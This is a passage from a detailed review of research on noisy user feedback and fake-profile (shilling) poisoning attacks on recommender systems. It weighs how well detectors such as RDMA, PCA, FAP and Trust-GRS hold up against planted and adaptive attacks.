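Kuaishou's survey can't show how many viewers who leave quickly are satisfied, because the question appears only after someone has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but someone who swipes away from a one-minute video after four seconds never gets the question. A short-watch filter would delete such views. To check the filter, a platform would have to ask some of the people who left early, and they are probably the least willing to answer.

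Chang and colleagues keep the ambiguous views and change how their model uses them. One part of the model predicts each kind of feedback from the video's length, the session and the user's general habits. A second part learns only from what the first leaves unexplained, so a ten-second watch counts for or against a video depending on what was normal in that situation. The model also combines watch time with likes, dislikes and survey answers, and it does not treat a missing answer as a negative one. In online tests on YouTube Shorts, the new model raised a measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The tests compared two whole ranking models, so we can't attribute the gain to better handling of short watches alone. Still, the result suggests that deleting ambiguous views is crude, because they are informative in context.

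### Who answers

These studies identify noise more authoritatively than a detector does, because the person who gave the feedback is the best available source on what it meant. But they cover few users. The 306 Moviepilot participants were about 0.03% of the site's users, and each had to volunteer and then answer at least 20 questions. People that patient may well rate more carefully than the average user, in which case the study underestimates the noise on the site.

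Platforms can ask far more people, but few answer. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those, so at most one view in 10,000 has an answer. Smaller services struggle too. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender for research whose unpaid users get a short weekly survey. The team keeps it short by measuring each aspect of the experience with a single question, and is considering whether it needs to offer incentives. The survey questions cover one newsletter or a week of them, which is useful for judging a recommender but too broad to identify which click was a mistake.

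A low response rate matters less if the people who answer resemble those who don't. But if half of all viewers are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied ones respond but only 1% of the others do, 75% of the answers will be favourable. Meta weights its responses to correct for this kind of bias. Weighting works for differences the platform can observe, such as how often someone uses the app, but may miss a difference in mood.

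Consistency tests and satisfaction questions don't help much against attackers. A script can give a film the same rating every time, so a fake profile could easily pass a consistency test that most of Jasberg and Sizov's honest participants would fail. An attacker who controls many accounts could also answer the satisfaction questions, and when genuine answers are this rare, a modest number of false ones might have a large effect.

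### Correcting feedback or deleting it

Once a platform has asked, it can often repair a rating that a filter would have thrown away. Amatriain, Pujol, Tintarev and Oliver presented a method for this at the 2009 conference of ACM RecSys under the title *Rate It Again*. The related patent application, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2011), in *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, sets out the procedure. It aims to delete as few ratings as possible and never invents a value that the user did not give. With a single re-rating and a tolerance of one star, it works like this:

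| First rating | Second rating | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Nothing; it deletes the rating |

When the ratings differ by no more than the tolerance, the system keeps the milder one, the one closer to the middle of the scale. Amatriain and colleagues reason that a mild rating has little influence on recommendations and so does little damage if it is wrong. The drawback is that if someone loves a film but gives it a 4 once while distracted, the system records the 4.

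In the 2009 experiments, which used data from the three rating sessions, adding one or two re-ratings per film reduced the RMSE of standard recommenders by up to 14%. The Netflix Prize offered a million dollars for a 10% reduction through better algorithms, though on different data. The 14% figure may overstate the benefit. If researchers correct the test ratings as well as the training ratings, part of any improvement comes from an easier test, because ratings closer to the middle are easier to predict.

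No site could ask its users to rate everything again, so the researchers also studied which users to ask and which ratings to ask about. Mild ratings are less consistent than extreme ones, but re-rating the extreme ones reduced the error more, because they influence recommendations more and because RMSE penalizes the large errors they tend to produce. The patent application also proposes asking everyone about a few films first, then going back only to the least consistent users. In some cases, a second rating of an old film was more useful than a first rating of a new one, which is surprising because researchers in this field usually want more data. This result is a better argument for asking users to re-rate films than the headline gain, because it takes users' effort into account.

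Some of the noise may be preventable. In *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues tested a rating page that shows users examples of their own earlier ratings while they decide on a new one. The examples appeared to help people rate more consistently. Users don't have to answer extra questions, but the method can't correct ratings already in the log.

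Deleting suspect feedback scales better than asking users about it. A filter can process every click overnight, while a platform with Kuaishou's response rate would get fewer than 20,000 answers if it asked about a million suspect views. But deletion is much harder to check. Al Jurdi and colleagues compared methods for handling noise with removing ratings at random. This is a sensible control, because if random deletion can match a filter's improvement, that improvement isn't evidence that the filter found the noise.

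For most platforms, surveying users is probably more useful for auditing a filter than for replacing it. Suppose a platform surveys a random sample of the views that its filter would delete and gets 400 answers, 120 of them from people who liked the video. Then about 30% of the planned deletions are genuine feedback, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if those who answered are typical. At a 2% response rate, getting 400 answers takes 20,000 questionnaires. A second sample, from views that the filter would keep, would show how much noise it misses.

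## Experiments with planted fake users: how detectors pick them out

Researchers who study attacks plant fake accounts themselves, because surveys wouldn't reliably reveal them. They then know exactly which accounts are fake and can count a detector's mistakes, which a platform can't do with its own log.

### The standard experiment

A full experiment has five steps:

1. Take a public dataset, often film ratings from MovieLens, and treat every user in it as genuine.
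2. Train a recommender and record how highly it ranks the target item.
3. Add fake profiles of a known type, usually between 1% and 10% of the number of real users.
4. Run the detector and compare the accounts it flags with the list of planted ones.
5. Delete the flagged accounts, retrain, and compare the target's rank with its rank in step 2.

Some studies stop after the fourth step and report recall, the share of fakes that the detector catches. They often also report precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake.

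Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, describes the classic hand-made profiles. The first four usually promote a target by giving it the top rating, and they differ in what else they rate:

- A random attack gives randomly chosen filler items ratings scattered around the average of all ratings on the site.
- An average attack rates each filler close to that item's own average, as Lam and Riedl's hundred accounts did.
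- A bandwagon attack adds top ratings for a few best-sellers, which many genuine users have also rated.
- A segment attack gives top ratings to items that one audience likes, such as famous horror films, and the lowest rating to the fillers.
- A love/hate attack demotes its target by giving it the lowest rating and all the fillers the highest.

Williams planted these profiles in MovieLens 100K, which holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, so a 1% attack adds nine or ten accounts. Without a detector, a 5% attack raised the target's predicted rating by about 1.4 points, enough to lift an average film to the top of the five-point scale.

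### Scoring one profile at a time

Chirita and co-authors built the earliest detector in 2005. According to *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems*, it relied on two features of a profile. One is Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement (RDMA), which measures how far a user departs from other people's ratings and gives more weight to departures on items that few people have rated:

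RDMA(u) = average, over the items i that u rated, of |u's rating of i − mean rating of i| / number of ratings of i

Here are three users who have each rated three items:

| User | Deviation / number of ratings, per item | RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user with ordinary tastes | 0.5/100, 1/80, 0.5/50 | 0.009 |
| Fake profile pushing a rare item | 3/4, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Honest fan of the same rare item | 2/4, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

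The fake user scores 27 times as high as the ordinary user but only 1.5 times as high as the fan. A threshold low enough to catch a slightly less extreme fake would also remove the fan.

Williams tested two variants. WDMA divides by the square of the number of ratings. In this example, the fake's WDMA score is about 460 times the ordinary user's but still only 1.5 times the fan's. WDA adds up the terms instead of averaging them, so an attacker can't dilute the score with fillers. If the fake rated 27 more items exactly at their averages, its RDMA would drop from 0.25 to 0.025, while its WDA would stay at 0.75.

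These features also fail when planted ratings dominate an item's mean. Suppose four people have given an obscure film 2 stars and 20 fake accounts give it 5. The mean rises to 4.5. The film now adds 0.5/24, or 0.02, to each fake account's total and 2.5/24, or 0.10, to each honest rater's, so the honest raters look more suspicious. Williams observed something similar in the largest attacks, where the fakes altered the statistics of the whole dataset and began to look normal.

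Chirita's other feature, Degree of Similarity with Top Neighbours (DegSim), compares a user with the k most similar other users:

DegSim(u) = (1/k) × the sum of similarity(u, v) over the k users v most similar to u

Similarity here is the correlation between two users' ratings of the items they have both rated. Fake users generated by the same method are often more similar to each other than real users are.

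General features like these were not enough to separate fakes from eccentric but genuine users, especially when the profiles were short. Williams therefore added features aimed at particular attacks. One sets aside the likely target and measures how closely the rest of the profile follows the item averages, which is suspiciously close in an average attack. Another, Filler Mean Target Difference (FMTD), is aimed at segment attacks:

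FMTD(u) = |average of u's top ratings − average of u's other ratings|

A segment profile contains only 5s and 1s, so its FMTD is 4, the highest possible value on a five-point scale. A user whose ratings other than 5s average 3.5 has an FMTD of 1.5. A third feature, Target Model Focus, compares profiles to detect whether many of them seem to be promoting the same item.

For random, average and bandwagon attacks, the most informative feature was the length of the profile. This probably overstates the value of length, because Williams averaged over attacks in which the fakes rated from 3% to 100% of the catalogue. No real user rates all 1,682 films, but a fake that rates 3% of them has about 50 ratings, fewer than the average genuine user's 106.

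A classifier that combined 15 features easily caught random and bandwagon attacks, even when the profiles were short. It had more trouble with short profiles from average and segment attacks. It also flagged up to about 3% of genuine users. At that rate, filtering a 1% attack removes about three genuine users for each fake, even if the classifier catches every fake. With no attack, ignoring the flagged users raised the mean absolute error only slightly, from 0.7742 to 0.7772, and the change was not statistically significant.

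### Finding fakes without labelled examples

A classifier needs examples of fakes to learn from. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors needed a great deal of training data and still had low precision. Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, presented an alternative that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for summarising many related variables with a few. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, later used it as a baseline. It works roughly as follows:

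1. Treat each user as a variable and each item as an observation. Put all users' ratings on a common scale and fill the empty cells with a fixed value, because PCA can't handle gaps.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of users' ratings rise and fall together.
3. Find the two or three patterns, called principal components, that account for most of this shared variation. Each user gets a coefficient for each pattern, showing how closely that user follows it.
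4. Use the coefficients as coordinates, and flag the r% of users closest to the origin.

This detector looks for points close to the centre, whereas an ordinary outlier detector looks for points far from it. Genuine users tend to rate the same popular films, so their ratings share patterns. Fake users with randomly chosen filler items have few rated items in common with anyone else, so their ratings show little of those patterns. Because these fakes are all generated the same way, they cluster near the centre.

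Shams and Leith tested PCA with fake users equal to 5% of users on two MovieLens datasets and a dense part of the Netflix data. When the fakes drew their filler items from the more popular 60% of items, PCA detected at least 96% of average and random attackers. It fails against fakes that rate only the most popular items. An attacker who knows how PCA works can easily make this change.

The high recall also depended on a generous cutoff, since Shams and Leith flagged 10% of all users. On MovieLens 100K, a 5% attack adds 47 fakes to the 943 real users, and the cutoff flags 99 accounts. Even if PCA catches all 47 fakes, it also removes 52 genuine users. In a 1% attack, it would remove at least 86 genuine users to catch nine fakes. A platform could avoid this by matching the cutoff to the attack's size, but only if it knew that size.

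Clustering also needs no labels. *Shilling Attack Detection* presents a two-phase method. The first phase uses multidimensional scaling to place users on a map, with those who behave alike close together. The second divides the users into clusters, with emphasis on their filler ratings, which are worth examining because a fake profile contains many of them, all generated by a single rule. *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* reviews another detector, which uses bisecting k-means to look for groups of cooperating accounts. This algorithm splits the users into two clusters around their average profiles, then repeatedly splits one of the resulting clusters.

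Someone still has to decide whether a tight cluster is an attack or a group of fans. A very small attack may not form its own cluster, because the algorithm can usually reduce the distances within clusters more by splitting a large group of genuine users than by separating five fake ones.

### Using the target to check the suspects

Fake users all have to rate the target item, even if they vary their filler items. *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2015) uses RDMA and DegSim to compare rating patterns, then examines what the suspicious profiles have in common.

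A later version replaces the first stage with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. Fakes are rare in the training data, so the method first creates artificial ones by blending fakes that lie near the boundary. The SVM then produces a rough list of suspects. In the second stage, the method counts how many suspects gave each item the top rating (or the lowest, for a demotion attack), treats any item with an unusually high count as a target, and keeps only the suspects who gave it that rating.

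Suppose the SVM flags 28 fakes and 50 genuine users. All 28 fakes gave one obscure film 5 stars, and so did four of the genuine users. The second stage removes these 32 accounts and clears the other 46 genuine users, raising precision from 36% to 88%. The improvement depends on the obscure film having more 5-star ratings from the suspects than any other film. If only three of the suspects were fakes, some popular film would have more, and the method would pick the wrong target. The second stage also can't catch a fake that the SVM missed unless it searches the whole dataset for users who promoted the target.

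Shams and Leith's detector checks items rather than users. In their recommender, each item has a short list of numbers describing who likes it. When a block of new ratings arrives, the detector recalculates the list and keeps the block out of training if the item has moved too far away from one reference group of users. It caught all the standard random and average attacks with a false alarm rate below 10%, as long as the item already had 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each user group. Obscure items, which are the easiest to manipulate, often have fewer. The "genuine" blocks in this test were also simulated from existing ratings, so the false alarm rate doesn't measure how often the detector would block real ratings when a film suddenly attracts a new audience.

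Other item-based detectors look for bursts of ratings. Shams and Leith point out that these detectors assume the fakes arrive within a short period, and that their results depend on how long an interval they examine.

### Following connections in a graph

A graph-based detector represents users and items as points and each interaction as a line between them. Suspicion spreads from suspicious items to the accounts that rated them, and from suspicious accounts to the items they rated. FAP, an established method, works this way, starting from a few accounts already known to be fraudulent.

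*Trust-GRS*, published by Mu, Liu and colleagues in 2025, presented a graph-based method that needs no known fraudsters. They observed that early in training, loss falls faster on fake data than on genuine data. Fakes are similar to one another, so the model learns them quickly. The pattern held for all nine attacks they examined. This supports Koh and colleagues' warning that planted points can have low loss.

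Deleting the data with the lowest loss was not a good enough defence. On ratings from Douban, a Chinese film site, the lowest 0.5% was entirely fake, but 18% of the lowest 5% was genuine. The recommender went on suggesting the target items even after the researchers had deleted up to 30% of the data, and the quality of its recommendations fell by as much as 41%. They therefore used only the most suspicious accounts, as a starting point:

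1. Train the recommender for five rounds and select the 0.5% with the lowest loss.
2. Draw a graph of those users and the items they rated.
3. Score the items with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. Items connected to more of the selected users get higher scores.
4. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and treat every item above 0.6 as a target.
5. Calculate how suspicious each user in the full dataset is from the items that user rated.

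The recommender then reweights suspicious users and items to give them less influence, rather than filtering them out. The researchers tested this on three datasets, with fakes equal to 5% of users. They used 12 attacks, most of which optimised the fake profiles to do more damage or look more normal. In every case, the target items disappeared completely from users' top-50 lists.

That perfect score depended on a cutoff of 0.6. At 0.8, three of the attacks still had some success on one dataset, and lowering the cutoff below 0.6 reduced recommendation quality by up to 31%. A platform would have to choose the cutoff without knowing which attack it faced. The rescaling in step 4 also always gives the highest-scoring item a 1, so the method will find at least one "target" even on a platform with no attackers. Mu and colleagues report that the method did little harm to recommendations on clean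 data, where presumably few items were affected.

### Different detectors, same attacks

Results from separate papers are hard to compare, because the papers use different data, attack sizes and cutoffs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *RecAD*, built a software library for running attacks and detectors under common settings. These are their results for the random attack, the simplest type:

| Detector | Labelled accounts needed | Precision | Recall | Genuine users flagged |
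|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Yes | 90% | 91% | 6.4% |
| CoDetector | Yes | 81% | 85% | 12.3% |
| DegreeSAD | Yes | 72% | 63% | 15.7% |
| SemiSAD | Some | Flagged nobody | 0% | 0% |
| PCA | No | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |

BayesDetector and CoDetector learn a numerical description of each user, then classify the user as genuine or fake. DegreeSAD checks whether a user's choices have the usual mix of popular and obscure items. SemiSAD learns from a small set of labelled accounts and many unlabelled ones.

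The comparison is uneven because the tests had different shares of fake accounts. Judging by the error rates, nearly 40% of the accounts were fake in the tests of BayesDetector, CoDetector and DegreeSAD, compared with about 5% in the PCA test. A lower share greatly reduces precision. If BayesDetector kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would fall from 90% to 43% with 5% fakes, and to about 13% with 1%.

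PCA caught none of the fakes in the RecAD test, which is hard to reconcile with the 96% or more that Shams and Leith measured. The cutoff explains part of the difference, because PCA flagged fewer than 2% of users and so could have caught at most about a third of the fakes. Since it didn't catch any, something else must also have differed, perhaps how the fakes chose their fillers or how sparse the table was.

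Wang and colleagues also tested FAP, but their figures for it on the random attack can't all be right. A precision of 92% with a false alarm rate of 70% would require more than 12 fake users for every genuine one.

### Small attacks

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, introduced GOAT, an attack that uses a neural network to generate realistic fake profiles. They also ran older, hand-designed attacks for comparison, and some detectors missed even those.

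The experiments used Douban, with 2,848 users, and Ciao, a British product-review site with 7,375 users and much sparser ratings. The number of fake users was 1% to 5% of the number of real users, and each fake rated no more than 35 films on Douban or 18 products on Ciao. At 1%, SemiSAD failed to detect the fakes on Douban, even with labels for half of the data. A detector that used item popularity missed the bandwagon attack on Ciao at 1%. PCA caught hardly any fakes on Ciao, whatever the type or size of the attack. All the detectors still classified genuine users with more than 95% precision and recall, which is easy when nearly all users are genuine.

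Several of the methods above struggle with small attacks because they rely on there being many fakes. If DegSim averages over 25 neighbours and an attack has only five accounts, at least 21 of each fake's neighbours are genuine. Williams's classifier, which had a feature for spotting a shared target, was very poor at identifying segment attacks of 0.5% but improved as the attacks grew. Larger attacks were also generally easier to detect in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

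Shams and Leith's detector fails when fakes are fewer than 1% of users. They argue that this matters little, because such a small attack can't move the targeted item far enough to improve its recommendations much. Several results in Wu and colleagues' study support them. On Douban, with 1% fakes promoting a single film, none of the three simplest attacks got the film into more than about 0.1% of users' top-ten lists.

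But this depends on the recommender and the attack. On Ciao, where PCA barely worked, a 1% random attack with 74 crude accounts put its target into the top ten for 4.5% of users (about 330 people) when the recommender had been trained to withstand small disturbances. The same attack reached fewer than 0.6% of users with the other three recommenders. Williams found that very small segment attacks could shift predictions for their intended audience as much as a 5% average attack did. *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series* puts the number of fakes needed to take an item to the top of an undefended recommender's list at about 1%. A detector that works only above 1% therefore misses attacks that can still be useful, particularly to attackers who care about one audience.

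### From detection to better recommendations

Neither Shams and Leith nor Wu and colleagues measured how recommendations changed after removing the flagged data. Williams did measure predictions after ignoring the flagged accounts. The classifier almost neutralised a 3% segment attack, but it protected the recommender less well than Chirita's simpler method against smaller segment attacks.

Mu and colleagues deleted the accounts that the older detectors flagged, retrained the recommender and counted how often the targets appeared in top-50 lists. On a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, most of their attacks got the targets into about 0.2% of the possible places. Deleting the accounts that PCA flagged left that figure almost unchanged. Deleting those that DegreeSAD flagged reduced it to zero for two attacks but had no effect on some others.

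Wang and colleagues found that PCA filtering sometimes moved the target items up the rankings after the average attack and after one that used a neural network. Both attacks had backfired. The target items had a top-ten hit ratio of 0.50% with no attack, 0.16% after the average attack and 0.23% after the neural network attack. The rise after filtering may therefore have been a partial return to normal, although Wang and colleagues concluded that detection had helped the attackers. To tell the difference, an experiment needs the result with no attack as well as the results before and after filtering.

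### How far the results carry over

Planted fakes are useful because their labels are exact, but experimenters have to assume that all the other users are genuine. Williams states that the experiments assume MovieLens contains no attackers. This is plausible for a research site where nobody sells anything, but less so for commercial review data such as Ciao's. If a dataset already contains fakes, any that a detector finds are counted as false alarms.

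Public datasets also leave out many of the users who are hardest to judge. MovieLens 100K includes only users with at least 20 ratings, and Wang and colleagues kept only users and items with at least ten interactions. On a working platform, many accounts are new and have rated only three or four items. A few unusual ratings would dominate such a user's RDMA score, so false alarm rates for new users may be higher than these studies report.

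A detector trained on labelled fakes may also have seen the type of attack it faces in the test. Williams trained the classifier on a mixture of the same attack types used in the test. The test used different users' data and, for the segment attack, different films, with Harrison Ford films in training and horror films in testing. This is a fair check that the classifier hadn't memorised particular titles, but it doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a new type of attack.

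## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the filter

Many planted attacks that researchers use to test detectors follow fixed recipes that are not adapted to the filter. A filter that catches them may depend on something an attacker can easily change. For example, Lam and Riedl's hundred fake accounts each rated all 3,404 films in the catalogue, so a rule that deletes every account with more than 1,000 ratings would have caught them all. An attacker who knew the rule could stop at 900 ratings per account, and the rule would catch none of them.

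Honest users misclick as often after a platform installs a filter as before, so last year's error rates are a reasonable guide to this year's. But a filter's good record against attackers may only mean that nobody has tried to get past it yet. Resnick and Sami's influence limits avoid this problem because they hold for almost any attack strategy, but the filters in this section have no such guarantee.

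### Five outlier filters and an attacker who knew them

The most general test comes from Koh and colleagues, who planned their attacks around specific filters. They used linear classifiers, simple models that sort examples into two classes by adding up weighted features, such as the number of times each word appears in an email. They tested five ways of scoring how anomalous a training example is:

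| Filter | An example looks suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | it is far from the average example of its class, such as the average spam email |
| Slab | it is far from that average along the line joining the two class averages, ignoring all other directions |
| Loss | a model trained on all the data, planted examples included, fits it badly |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | much of it lies outside the few main patterns that account for most of the data |
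| Nearest neighbours | it is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The attacker could add planted examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. On the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary email, this meant about 124 planted messages and about 210 removed ones, so a filter could have removed every planted message. The classifier's error rate on test emails still rose from 3% to 24%. On film reviews from IMDB, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%, compared with 23% under the earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. The filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, so testing against only those attacks would have made the filters look reliable.

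The filters failed for two reasons. The loss, SVD and nearest-neighbour scores depend heavily on the data they are fitted to, so planted examples can make one another look normal. The two scores based on class averages are harder to distort, since 3% of the data barely moves an average. But this stability also makes them predictable, and an attacker who can predict where the threshold will fall can look for the most harmful examples that would still pass the filter.

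Koh and colleagues found that increasing regularisation could make the classifier more vulnerable, even though regularisation seems a natural second defence because it discourages a model from relying too heavily on any one example.

Their attacker had unusual advantages, including the clean training data, the test data and knowledge of the defender's training procedure. They concede that a real attacker might have fewer advantages, but argue that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. They considered only automatic filters. A planted email is a list of word counts, and a person reading it might see at once that no sentence could contain those words.

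This is only indirect evidence about recommenders. The attacks were meant to raise a classifier's overall error, while most attacks on recommenders promote one item and leave average accuracy almost unchanged. The reasons the filters failed probably apply to recommenders too, because recommender filters also use neighbours, training loss and main patterns of variation, but the amount of damage may differ.

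### Optimised fake profiles

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) ran a comparable test on a neural-network recommender. They treated the design of fake profiles as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to get the target into as many top-ten lists as possible with a limited number of accounts and ratings per account. Before training, they removed suspect accounts with the two-stage detector that combines an SVM with a search for the apparent target.

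The test favoured the defender in one respect. For each type of attack, the researchers trained a separate detector on 300 fakes generated by that attack and 300 genuine users. A platform would rarely have such good examples of an attack it had not yet seen.

On MovieLens 100K, the detector was nearly perfect against the two hand-made attacks. It missed between 0.2% and 4% of the fakes and wrongly removed fewer than 0.1% of genuine users, which is less than one person. Against fakes optimised for an older kind of recommender, it still missed less than 6%. Against the new attack, it missed 23% to 38% of the fakes and removed about 13% of genuine users. Converted to heads, with 943 genuine users on the site, the results were:

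| Fakes planted | Fakes caught | Genuine users removed | Target's hit ratio, no filter | Target's hit ratio, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 119 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| 9 | 6 | 120 | 0.0046 | 0.0029 |
| 28 | 21 | 121 | 0.0100 | 0.0045 |
| 47 | 36 | 122 | 0.0151 | 0.0067 |

With no attack, the hit ratio was 0.0025. In the largest attack, the filter removed about two thirds of the increase in hit ratio, but the target still appeared in 2.7 times as many lists as it would have without the attack.

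The filter seems to delete a lot of genuine data for that benefit. A hit ratio of 0.0025 is about two people out of 943, 0.0151 is about 14, and 0.0067 is about six. The filter kept one film out of roughly eight people's lists and deleted the histories of about 120 genuine users to do so. With nine fakes, it kept the film out of fewer than two people's lists. The trade-off would be better if many attackers were active at once, because the same removals might then protect many items. It would also be better for an unpopular film. The largest attack raised the hit ratio of unpopular films from zero to 0.0206, or about 19 people, but Huang and colleagues ran the filter only on randomly chosen films.

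False alarms may also explain part of the apparent protection. Huang and colleagues note that in the smallest attacks, the detector removed many genuine users who had rated the target. Removing genuine users who rated an item also lowers its hit ratio, so a low hit ratio after filtering doesn't necessarily mean the filter found the fake users.

The detector's second stage is meant to clear genuine users whom the SVM flagged by mistake. Against random attacks, it reduced the share of genuine users flagged from about 1% to 0.01%, but against the optimised attack, the share only fell from 14.1% to 12.9%. This is probably because the SVM had already flagged about 133 genuine users. The second stage treats any film with more than about four top ratings from flagged users as a possible target, and in a group that large, many popular films would exceed that threshold.

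The SVM's false alarm rate was the same at every attack size, so it would presumably flag about as many genuine users on a day with no attack.

### A detector that missed crude attacks too

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang, Gong and colleagues optimised fake profiles to attack a recommender that represents users and items as points in a graph and suggests items that a random walk from the user often reaches. They trained a detector on 150 fakes from each attack and 150 genuine users. The detector wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine users on a film dataset and 7% on a sparser video dataset, and it missed 16% to 50% of the optimised fakes.

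The detector often did no better against simple attacks than against optimised ones. When fake accounts equalled 5% of users on the video dataset, it missed 50% of those from the optimised attack and 51% to 55% of those from the simple attacks. Optimisation made the attack better at promoting its target, but in this case it didn't make the fake accounts harder to find.

The misses also tended to increase with the size of the attack, whereas Huang and colleagues found the opposite. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger groups of fakes contain more varied patterns. A platform therefore can't assume that larger attacks will be easier to detect.

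The largest optimised attack on the video dataset, with fakes equal to 5% of users, put its target into 29.7% of users' top-ten lists before filtering and 17.9% after. The filter had removed half of the fakes, so it makes sense that the result is close to the 18.3% that an unfiltered attack achieved with fakes equal to 3% of users. An attacker could presumably make up most of the difference by creating twice as many accounts.

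The filter also appears to have reduced genuine exposure. With no attack, the target items' average hit ratio on the film dataset was 0.0022 without the filter and zero with it. On the video dataset, the ratio fell from 0.0019 to 0.0008. Fang and colleagues don't discuss the drop, but we would expect it if false alarms removed some of the few people who linked those items to everyone else.

Neither attack was fully adaptive in the sense used by Koh and colleagues. Both teams limited the number of ratings per account to avoid obvious detection, but they optimised the profiles for promotion and measured detection afterwards. Huang and colleagues expect that an attacker who planned around their detector could escape it more often. These results may therefore overstate how well the filter works, especially since the detectors were also trained on the same attacks they faced.

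### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have mostly used older filters against newer attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) strengthened three existing attacks and tested the original and strengthened versions against PCA filtering. On a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, the filter lowered the targets' hit ratios by 1% to 13%. The targets would have had some hits without an attack, so the filter may have removed a larger share of what the attacks added.

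The strengthened attacks promoted their targets more effectively but were not consistently better at surviving the filter. PCA did little against either version, as in the 2025 experiments with Trust-GRS. In all 12 comparisons, PCA reduced the hit ratio less than a robust training method that keeps every user and trains the model to withstand small disturbances adjusted to each user.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) attacks generative recommenders, which give each item a short code and generate the code of the next item much as a language model generates the next word. The attack promotes an item only to people who have just interacted with a particular popular product. In one example, it moved a metal clamp from outside the top 50 suggestions to first place for someone whose last item was a best-selling digital caliper.

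When fake histories made up 1% of the training data, the share of top-ten lists containing the target rose by 23 to 52 percentage points among users in that situation. Recommendations for everyone else were about as accurate as before.

The researchers then ran FAP, the established graph-based detector, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of the injected users, about what it would have caught by flagging accounts at random.

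This is strong evidence that FAP failed, but weaker evidence that the attack's design caused the failure. FAP started from five accounts selected for their activity, the number of items in their profiles and the rarity of those items, rather than from known fraudsters. The study also reports FAP's results only for the new attack, so it's unclear whether FAP would have caught a cruder one on the same data.

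A second detector, which measures how unusual a history looks in the recommender's internal representation, allows that comparison. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random fake history as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.88 to 0.94 against a bandwagon attack but only 0.64 to 0.71 against the new one, which is better than guessing but probably not good enough to justify deleting accounts automatically.

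### What real attackers know

Some object that real attackers know less than simulated ones. Researchers have tested whether this matters, and found that it depends on what the attacker doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues' attack worked almost as well when the attacker knew only some of the ratings. On the larger MovieLens dataset, it reached a hit ratio of 0.0099 with full knowledge of the ratings and 0.0092 with only 30% of them. On MovieLens 100K, the result also hardly changed when the real neural network had a different number of layers from the one the attacker had assumed.

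Not knowing the type of recommender weakened the attack much more. Fang and colleagues designed their attack for a graph-based system and then used it on one based on matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and item. The optimised fakes lost nearly all their advantage over random ones. But on the video dataset, every attack with fakes equal to 1% of users, however crude, still put its target into about 41% of top-ten lists.

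Newer attacks have reduced this handicap. Xie and colleagues found that an existing attack raised hit ratios by 32% on the recommender it was planned for and by 16% to 22% on three others. In a separate test on a recommender the attacker had not planned for, the existing attack raised the top-20 hit ratio from 0.0294 to only 0.0311, while a strengthened version raised it to 0.0434.

The AlignPoison attacker did not need access to the model or to users' histories, but did need to query the recommender for suggestions. A platform could limit these queries, but the limit would have to be strict. On a dataset of short videos, limiting the attacker to 100 queries reduced the attack's effect by less than one percentage point, and limiting it to 20 reduced the effect by about five.

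These tests vary what the attacker knows about the recommender. The recommender studies don't measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the filter, because their attackers don't plan around a particular filter.

### The price of accounts and of hiding

Attackers also have to pay for accounts, which may be the best argument for using an imperfect filter. If a filter catches half of the fake accounts, an attacker who wants 47 to survive has to create about 94. If it catches 36 of every 47, the attacker has to create about 200. Some attacks would then no longer be worth the money, even though the filter could still be beaten.

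None of these studies tests that argument, because none estimates the price of an account. They set attack size as a percentage of users, which makes the cost of an attack on a large platform hard to judge. One per cent is nine accounts on MovieLens 100K and 100,000 on a site with 10 million users. The calculation above also assumes that the catch rate stays the same as the attack grows, but the rate fell in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

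Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that hiding can weaken an attack. When they no longer required every fake account to rate the target, the hit ratio of their largest attack fell from 0.0151 to 0.0064, and the simpler attacks stopped working. The optimised attack still more than doubled the target's natural exposure, so an attacker could make the second stage of the team's detector much less useful and still promote the target.

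*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) compares several versions of one attack on MovieLens 100K. FAP caught about 29% of the fakes from the best-hidden versions, which put the target into 13% to 16% of top-five lists. It caught about half of the fakes from three stronger versions, which put the target into 22% to 23% of lists. The trade-off between strength and concealment wasn't strict, since the original version was weaker than those three and easier to catch than the best-hidden ones.

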